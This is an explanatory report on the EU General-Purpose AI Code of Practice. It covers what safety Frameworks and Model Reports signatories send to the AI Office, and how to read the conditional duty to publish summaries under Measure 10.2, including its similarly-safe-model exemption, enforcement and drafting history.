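# Public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

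## What is the Code of Practice, and which safety documents does it require?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted it, and it came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presents it as a tool developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its three chapters are Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security.

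If developers of the most advanced models sign the Safety and Security chapter, they must send two kinds of document to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The Framework is a company-wide account of how the developer assesses and reduces large-scale risks. The Model Report explains why the developer thinks a particular model is safe enough to release. The AI Office receives both documents almost in full. The public gets at most a summary, and only under a condition set in Measure 10.2 of the chapter.

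### Which models pose systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on a small class of models, those "with systemic risk". In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues reprint the Act's definition of systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the developer through the businesses that build on its model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

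High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as models improve. A model can be among the most advanced one year and ordinary two years later. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged this and put the number of companies developing such models at "a handful".

That definition is hard to apply to a model on the day its training ends, so the law adds a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations) in total. Because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities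 or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act and reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

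The chapter narrows the matter further for those who sign it. Every signatory must examine four risks for each model, whatever else it finds:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

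### What the law demands and what a signature proves

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the Commission of the model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 does not require the provider to publish anything.

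The Center for AI Safety pointed out in *AI Safety Newsletter #59* that the Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not explain how. Companies and regulators therefore could not be sure what was enough to comply. The Code explains how in ten commitments, each with more specific "measures".

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

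Signing the Code mainly gives a company a simpler relationship with its supervisor, the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code will focus on monitoring that adherence. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance by other adequate means and is expected to explain them, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Initially, the Commission would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it had not implemented all of them immediately after signing.

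Under the chapter's statement of objectives, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. The AI Office can therefore accept that a company follows the Code and still find a breach of Article 55. *AI Act*, a guide to the Code by the law firm UGGC Avocats, contradicts this by telling companies that adherence should bring them a "presumption of compliance". Signatories may also withdraw at any time. The Commission must review the text at least every two years, and when it updates the text, it will invite companies to sign again.

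### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The other twelve are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a decision Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (31 July 2025). xAI owes the AI Office the same Framework and Model Reports as OpenAI or Google, but it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

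The European Commission's list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, and an earlier version of the list included Accexible, which is no longer on it. The Commission does not explain changes to the list.

Meta notably refused to sign the Code, announcing its decision on 18 July 2025. According to Euronews, it said the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI". Meta is still bound by the AI Act, but it doesn't have to comply in the way the Code sets out, including its provisions on Frameworks, Model Reports and public summaries.

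The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Frameworks the AI Office holds. Most general-purpose models are not classed as systemic-risk models, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models are. A company with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, can still sign the chapter. The European Commission then expects it to specify which of its models it will treat under the chapter's rules. The list of signatories does not show which companies have no systemic-risk model and no plans for one.

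### What the AI Office receives

The table sets out the contents of the two documents, with the part of the chapter that requires each item.

| Document | Where in the chapter | What the signatory has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Measure 1.1, opening | An outline of current and planned processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk |
| Framework | Measure 1.1, point 1 | The "trigger points" for lighter tests during a model's life, with reasons |
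| Framework | Measure 1.1, point 2(a) | The criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers, with reasons |
| Framework | Measure 1.1, point 2(b) | An outline of the safety and security measures needed at each tier |
| Framework | Measure 1.1, point 2(c) | Forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Framework | Measure 1.1, point 2(d) | Whether, and by what process, governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed |
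| Framework | Measure 1.1, points 3 and 4 | Who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company will update the Framework |
| Model Report | Measure 7.1 | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, past and expected use, versions, and the model specification |
| Model Report | Measure 7.2 | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail, and how the company took the decision |
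| Model Report | Measure 7.3, point 1 | Risk estimates and all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Model Report | Measure 7.3, points 2 and 3 | Safety measures and their limitations; the security goal and the measures that meet it |
| Model Report | Measure 7.3, point 4 | An outline of development plans for the next six months |
| Model Report | Measure 7.4 | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or reasons why no outsider evaluated the model |
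| Model Report | Measure 7.5 | Information on any material change that the model brings to the wider risk landscape |

Much of a Framework depends on its risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the signatory defines by what a model can do. As a hypothetical example, a low tier for cyberattacks might be a model that speeds up a skilled attacker's work, and a higher one a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks that all of them have to examine, but they may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

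The company uses these tiers to forecast, for each risk, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Samwald and colleagues allow the forecast to be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. In effect, the regulator has each company's own prediction of when its models will become more dangerous.

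Some of the other requirements are weaker than they seem. The company must describe whether outsiders influence its decisions to proceed and, if so, how, so a company that gives outsiders no influence can comply by saying so. Most of the Framework need only be "high-level" description. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them and leave a safety margin.

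The Code requires the company to assign four roles for managing risk: oversight, day-to-day ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance that the arrangement works. More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of these roles and a detailed checklist, because this area most needed clarification.

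The Model Report has to include a model specification, which describes how the company intends the model to behave: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The specification includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. The report also has to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

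The central part of the report is the company's argument for going ahead. The company explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it has left, and it lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, so it sets some of the triggers for updates itself.

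Along with its evaluation results, the company describes how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans where a comparison exists. It also provides at least five random samples of test inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can judge the scores for itself. If a grading error spoils one output in ten, a random sample of five will miss it about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and this power may matter more than the minimum. The company must also hand over any particular run that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

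The security section starts with a goal that names the attackers the company's defences are meant to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, which the chapter's glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros to spend. The company then lists all its security measures and explains how they meet the goal. If it uses an alternative to a measure on the chapter's list, it must justify the choice.

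Outside evaluators are the main check on the company's own account. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) requires independent evaluation unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company must include the evaluators' reports in its Model Report as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

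The forward-looking parts are probably the ones a company would least want a competitor to read. The six-month plan covers the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that the company intends to use to develop the model further, and how the model's successors may differ in capability. The material on the risk landscape can include new scaling laws (patterns that relate a model's performance to factors such as its size or training compute), more efficient architectures, and signs that a model's written reasoning is becoming harder for people to follow.

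All of this still rests largely on what companies write about themselves. Civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell make that complaint in an open letter reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. The samples and outside evaluations partly address this, but a company still runs most of the tests and writes the argument for release. The newsletter also reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent safety incidents, including how they have changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

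### When the documents are due

A company must confirm its Framework (give it the required internal approvals) no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office must get unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation. A new signatory's Framework should therefore reach the AI Office about a week before launch at the latest.

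The company must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months after a launch, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or that it may not be following it. The reassessment must record any failures to follow the Framework. However, Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates, each update with a log of changes, so the company doesn't automatically have to send the record of failures.

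Model Reports have a tighter schedule, with less time for scrutiny. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The measure does not give the AI Office a set period to read the report before launch, and the company does not need its approval. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then send an interim version without delay, including its justification for proceeding and the information on the risk landscape.

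Measure 7.6 obliges the company to update the report after launch whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, a material change in how people use the model, or better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. The company must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time", but if a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

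A company must update the model reports for its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Code waives this requirement if the model has not changed, if the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month to replace it, or if the model is no riskier than an accepted model on any systemic risk. Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed reports where their limited capacity requires it.

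The schedule for Model Reports depends on when a model reaches the market, which matters for models that a company first uses internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models extends the rules to a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Internal research that does neither may fall outside the rules. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, including before release, but sets no date for a Model Report on a model that has not reached the market.

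Signatories also give the AI Office information outside the two documents. They have to report serious incidents, within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. They keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years, and provide them when the AI Office asks.

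### Who may read them

Article 78 of the AI Act governs confidentiality, and Samwald and colleagues apply it to everything that signatories send to the AI Office under the chapter. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the official explanation of the principle, lists what authorities must protect: above all intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but also public and national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. An unredacted Model Report concerns several of these, since it can contain a company's research plans and a description of its defences against theft.

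Article 78 restricts disclosure by the authorities that receive the documents. It does not stop a company from publishing its own, and Measure 7.7 allows a company to deliver a Model Report "through a publicly accessible link". Access to a Framework or Model Report outside the AI Office therefore depends primarily on the company that wrote it and on Measure 10.2, the only measure in the chapter that can require the company to publish part of either document.

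## When must a signatory publish a summary?

A signatory must publish a summary of its Framework or of a Model Report when that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if the model is no riskier than one already accepted. The Code does not define "necessary", so depending on how strictly one reads the word, signatories could have to publish almost nothing or something about nearly every leading model.

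### What Measure 10.2 requires

Samwald and colleagues write that signatories will publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines both whether a company has to publish and how much. A company could therefore be required to publish a summary of its cyberattack tests and nothing else about the model.

A signatory must publish a summary once the condition is met, although people often call the measure optional. The chapter uses "will publish", the same form as in the duty to give the AI Office a Model Report, and uses "may" for real options, such as the shorter reports open to small companies. The duty also covers updates, so a signatory might need to revise its public summary with each six-monthly update of the Model Report, if the revision meets the condition.

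The company may remove from the summary sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safety or security measures, such as a description of how a filter recognises questions about nerve agents. It can withhold far less from the AI Office.

The chapter does not define sensitive commercial information. It also does not require the company to mark what it has removed, give reasons, or weigh its commercial interest against the risk. Taken literally, the measure would let a company remove the result that made publication necessary. That would defeat the measure's purpose, and a regulator would probably reject it.

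The summary of a Model Report must contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures in place. The glossary defines systemic risk assessment as identifying the risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable, so a summary that gives test scores but omits the company's conclusion on acceptability does not meet the requirement. Still, "high-level" is a weak standard, and a company could meet it without giving a single score or naming an outside evaluator. The measure sets no minimum content for the summary of a Framework.

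Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publishing a summary, although the chapter sets one for sending each full document to the AI Office. A company that published a summary eight months after launch would not clearly have broken the measure, even though people would have been using the model all that time.

The Code doesn't set a format for the summaries either, and only suggests that companies might publish them on their websites. Without a template, two companies' summaries may be hard to compare. The Code's Transparency chapter, by contrast, comes with a Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission offers as a download.

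The measure also doesn't specify who judges what is necessary, so the company decides first. Elsewhere in the chapter, a company may deliver a Model Report late only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Measure 10.2 has no similar check, and a company that decides not to publish doesn't have to announce that decision.

A signatory that doesn't publish a summary may still have to record that decision. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation and to show them to the AI Office on request. A decision not to publish is arguably one of these. If so, the AI Office, but not the public, could find out why a summary is missing.

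### A narrow reading and a broad one

On a narrow reading, a company must publish a summary only if it cannot assess or mitigate the risk in any other way. A company that has tested its model, added safeguards and sent a full report to the AI Office will usually believe it has managed the risk without publishing, so the requirement would rarely apply. It could apply if a company lets anyone download a model and later finds that a simple change disables the safeguards. The company doesn't know who has copies, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

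On a broad reading, publication is necessary whenever it meaningfully helps to assess or reduce a risk. A summary could let outside researchers check the company's reasoning, alert other developers to a danger their own models may share, and help businesses that build on the model prepare for its weaknesses. Most new frontier models would then need a summary.

The European Commission published a method for settling questions like this in its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, the part of the chapter about who manages risk inside a company. The method starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then moves to the surrounding text and related law, and then to the purpose. It also includes two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a provision so that it has some practical effect. The report does not apply the method to Measure 10.2, but the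 same steps work there.

The ordinary meaning of "necessary" favours the narrow reading. A thing is necessary if one can't do without it, and the drafters could have written "useful" or "appropriate", a word they use throughout the chapter. However, the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Many routine safeguards have to be "appropriate", and therefore necessary, so a step can evidently be necessary in this chapter's sense without being a last resort.

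The best-known argument for the broad reading comes from the surrounding text. Samwald and colleagues define "systemic risk mitigations" to include "governance mitigations", meaning those under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Measure 10.2 is part of Commitment 10, so publishing a summary counts as a systemic risk mitigation. This answers the objection that publication is only public relations, but it doesn't prove that publication is necessary for any particular model. If every listed mitigation were automatically necessary, the condition at the start of Measure 10.2 would have no effect.

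Whether a signatory must publish depends largely on whose assessment the summary is meant to help, which the measure doesn't specify. If only the company's and the AI Office's assessments count, publication adds little, because both already have the full documents. The glossary partly supports this reading, because it defines systemic risk assessment in terms of steps that signatories carry out themselves.

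But signatories also need information about one another's models. Measure 3.1 requires each signatory to gather information beyond its own model, and its examples include web searches and market analyses of what other models can do. One signatory can use another's summary directly in its own assessment. Measure 10.2 also refers to systemic risks in general, whereas many other measures refer to risks "stemming from the model". That may just be loose drafting, but it fits the broad reading better.

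Recital (i) requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and it calls purposive interpretation "particularly important" because AI develops so fast. A duty to publish that almost never applies would do little for that objective. But the condition for publishing, that it be necessary to mitigate risk, uses nearly the same words as the objective, so the objective does not help a reader determine when publication is necessary.

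Under the proportionality principle in recital (c), the level of detail in documentation and reporting should match the risk. This suggests fuller summaries for the most dangerous models and brief ones, or none, for the rest. It also gives a company some protection against demands for detail that would be costly to disclose and from which outsiders would learn little.

The narrow reading does worst when judged by practical effect. Measure 10.2 ends by exempting models that are no riskier than an accepted one. If companies had to publish only in emergencies, this exemption would hardly matter, because even the riskiest model would usually need no summary. The exemption makes much more sense if the drafters expected riskier models to need a summary as a rule. This doesn't strictly prove that they did, because exempting some models does not entail that all others need a summary.

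The most convincing reading is therefore closer to the broad one. A signatory should publish a summary when it would give outsiders information they need to assess or reduce a risk and cannot get through confidential reports to the AI Office. It is hard to argue that no outsider needs such information about a model clearly more capable than its predecessors. A company could still reasonably defend the narrow reading based on the word "necessary".

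### Guidance from the AI Office

The AI Office could settle the matter, because recital (i) also requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter asked the Office to keep explaining how to comply as the technology develops, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

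The Office has done so for other parts of the chapter. It chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories work out how to apply the Code consistently. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring models after release and "marginal risk" clauses, as well as copyright questions about web crawlers, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The Office has also reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

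None of this guidance is about when to publish a summary. The Taskforce may have discussed Measure 10.2 at another meeting, but no definition of "necessary" is widely known.

A marginal-risk argument is that a model adds little danger because comparable models are already available. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office will accept clauses based on this argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The Office may also want strong evidence for the exemption from the public summary, because that too depends on a comparison with an existing model.

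### How a model qualifies for the exemption

The exemption probably exists because the law's compute threshold covers more models than the drafters had in mind. The chairs said in their statement that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier, and people would learn little from a full assessment and publication for each one.

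To use the exemption, a company compares its new model with a "safe reference model" under Appendices 2.1 and 2.2. It does so for one systemic risk at a time:

1. **Choose a reference.** The older model must have been on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
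2. **Know the reference well enough.** The appendix assumes this for a company's own models. To use another developer's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters (the numerical values it learned in training).
3. **Compare the ways things could go wrong.** The company must not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario for the new model.
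4. **Compare benchmark scores.** On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight tests, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
5. **Look for other differences.** There must be no known difference, for instance in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

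The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. It explains the comparison in its Model Report so the AI Office can check it, but the public has no right to see it.

Each comparison is between one version of each model. So a company that offers one version with strong safeguards and another with weak ones can't use the safer version to exempt both.

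The company also chooses which benchmarks are relevant. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, that providers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. A claim that a model is similarly safe involves all three. The justification that providers must give the AI Office addresses part of her complaint, but it is private.

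Small increases could add up if each exempt model became the reference for the next. With a "minor" gain of one point each time, the tenth successor would score ten points above the original. Appendix 2.1 doesn't explicitly forbid using an exempt model as a reference, but it seems to prevent it, because a later reference must have completed the full assessment, and an exempt model has usually skipped parts of it, such as outside evaluation.

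A reference model can also lose its status, for example when new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped for the newer model.

### An example with three models

Suppose a company put a model on the market in March 2026 after a full assessment and now uses it as its reference model. The company plans to release three more: a stronger flagship, a small successor, and a model specialised in cybersecurity. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more dangerous capability. Scores from repeated runs of the same model differ by about one point.

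| Model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Loss of control | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Exempt from a public summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 62 | 40 | 55 | 48 | Not applicable |
| Flagship | 78 | 57 | 71 | 60 | No |
| Small successor | 51 | 33 | 46 | 49 | Probably |
| Cyber model | 60 | 39 | 74 | 47 | Depends on the reading |

The flagship model scores well above the reference on all four risks, so it can't use the exemption. Even so, the company has to publish a summary only if one is necessary. On the narrow reading, it could cite its safeguards and its report to the AI Office as reasons to publish nothing. On the broad reading, researchers and other developers need to know what the model can do and how the company contains it, so the company must publish a summary.

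The small successor scores lower on three risks and one point higher on manipulation. That difference is within the normal variation between runs, but the company also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error, so it would be wise to repeat the test. If the gap persisted, the company could argue that one point does not materially change the risk.

Low scores alone don't qualify a model for the exemption, though. If the reference model only answers questions and its successor can operate a computer unattended for days, the company may have to consider a new way of losing control of the successor. The successor would then lose the exemption for that risk despite its lower score.

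The cyber model exposes a gap in the drafting. Under Appendix 2.2 it is similarly safe for three risks and riskier for one. Measure 10.2, however, exempts "the model" if it is a similarly safe or safer model, as though a model had one overall status. There are three ways to apply this:

- The model must qualify on every risk. The cyber model fails on cyberattack, so the exemption doesn't apply at all.
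- The model need only qualify on one risk. The cyber model is then exempt, although its cyberattack score is 19 points above the reference.
- The exemption applies risk by risk. The company need not summarise its findings on the other three risks but may have to publish those on cyberattack.

The most natural solution is to require the model to qualify for the exemption on every risk. It would be absurd to exempt a model with a dangerous new ability because it is no better than its predecessor at manipulation, and under recital (i) signatories are to avoid readings that frustrate the chapter's purpose. A company's lawyer could point to Measure 7.6, on updating Model Reports, where one ground for skipping the six-monthly update is that the model is similarly safe or safer "for each identified systemic risk". The lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to require this and chose not to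 in Measure 10.2. Applying the exemption risk by risk is also defensible, because "insofar as necessary" already allows a partial summary.

For the Framework, the exemption applies only if all of the company's models are similarly safe or safer. The flagship does not meet that condition, so the company does not qualify. Even without the flagship, the company would have to show that its March 2026 reference model was no riskier than some earlier accepted model. Companies at the frontier will rarely be able to show this, so in practice the Framework exemption is for companies whose models are all behind the frontier.

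### What the Commission can do about a missing summary

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Article 101 allows it to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same ceiling for breaches of the transparency rules that also took effect on 2 August.

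The Commission can use these powers to enforce the Act, not the voluntary Code, and Article 55 contains no duty to publish. It therefore probably can't fine a company just for breaking Measure 10.2. It would have to show that, by not publishing a summary, the company had failed to assess or mitigate a risk as Article 55 requires. A signatory that ignores the measure also weakens its claim that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and it may have to prove compliance another way.

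The AI Office's obvious first step is to request information from the company under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, such a request can cover any additional information needed to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The Office could ask why the company had published no summary and what records it kept of the decision. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company might therefore face a greater legal risk from a misleading explanation than from the missing summary.

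If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. This would be an indirect way to enforce a publishing duty, but it could show that a supposedly similar model is more dangerous than its reference model, so the exemption would no longer apply. The Commission might then request publication as a corrective measure under Article 93, arguing that outsiders need the information to protect themselves. It is not known to have tried this.

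Outsiders can alert the AI Office to a missing summary. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. An employee who knew that a company had left out an important risk or a customer who needed the summary could use one of these.

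The Commission cannot enforce the rules for models released before August 2025 until August 2027, a year later than for newer models (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The delay and the exemption together create a loophole. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a safe reference even if it never had a Model Report. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named in their statement as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, all meet the date requirement. A company could release a small model in 2026, compare it with one of its own models from before that date and publish nothing about either. The loophole is of little use for flagship models, which are now far more capable than those of mid-2025.

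The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had made its first requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler represents providers in dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

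None of the reported questions concerns Measure 10.2. According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered model security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, and these could have touched on public summaries. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and the requests did not in themselves establish any breach.

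The same round of requests did enforce a different duty to publish. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. Mondaq reports that the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published this summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance. The Office could identify those companies by checking whether a summary existed, but to find a breach of Measure 10.2, it would first have to decide that a summary of the framework or model report was necessary.

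## Why did a duty to publish become a conditional one?

In December 2024 the drafters of the Code wanted every signatory with a systemic-risk model to publish its Framework and its Model Reports, or similar documents. By March 2025 they had limited publication to what was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and they kept that condition in the final text, as Measure 10.2. They explained in writing that they had made an earlier, smaller concession because companies complained. They gave no reason for the condition in the commitment that introduced it, so any account of its origin rests partly on inference.

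### Four versions of the measure

| Version | What signatories had to publish | When the duty applied | What they could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Information about systemic risks, apparently including Model Reports | No condition is known | Apparently less than in the second draft |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Frameworks, and Model Reports or similar documents such as system cards | Always | Details that would substantially increase systemic risk; sensitive commercial information, if the harm of disclosing it outweighed the benefit to society |
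| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks | Where necessary to enable assessment and mitigation of those risks | Left to a separate measure, II.16.1 |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports | If and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, with an exemption for similarly safe or safer models | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safety or security measures |

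The law firm A&O Shearman, in *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, lists "appropriate public transparency about systemic risks" among the first draft's commitments. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote that they had revised this commitment because providers found publishing Model Reports "overly burdensome" and beyond the requirements of the AI Act. This reaction is the clearest evidence of what the commitment meant in practice, since providers would hardly have objected to publishing the reports unless they thought the first draft required it.

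The revised version, Commitment 21, was still demanding. At a minimum, signatories had to publish the Framework and the Model Reports, or similar documents. The stated aim was "aiding the wider ecosystem, including the public and external researchers" to understand and mitigate systemic risks, especially because the science of assessing them was young.

The drafters also proposed three performance indicators for checking whether a company had kept the commitment. The company would publish a new or updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. It would publish a redacted Model Report and a document summarising that report within five days of releasing the model on the EU market. The drafters called all the indicators in the draft preliminary.

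The indicators also did not fit the commitment well. Together, they called for both a Model Report and a summary of it, but the drafters noted that a system card could replace a summarised or redacted Model Report. They added that companies typically published such cards with their most advanced models. For individual models, the December minimum may therefore have required little more than the leading companies were already doing. The larger additions were the duty to publish Frameworks and the proposed deadlines.

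The rule on redactions came almost word for word from a promise that companies had already made. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers agreed to be publicly transparent about their safety measures, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, 2025). The Code's drafters were slightly stricter, because Commitment 21 required the increase in risk to be substantial, while the Seoul wording accepted any increase. It is therefore hard to call the December version a radical demand from Brussels.

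The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same drafters, added the condition. Under its Commitment II.16, signatories would publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". None of the draft's other 15 safety and security commitments applied only "where necessary".

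In both the second and third drafts, the drafters' working principles required every measure in the Code to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. In December, the drafters evidently thought that a general duty to publish passed this test. In March, they added a necessity test to the commitment itself, so necessity had to be judged case by case.

The proposed deadlines disappeared because the drafters simplified the Code by removing all its performance indicators. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. Nothing suggests that anyone singled out the publication deadlines. The drafters could have moved these deadlines into the measure itself, as they did for the documents that go to the AI Office, but they didn't.

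### What changed after March 2025

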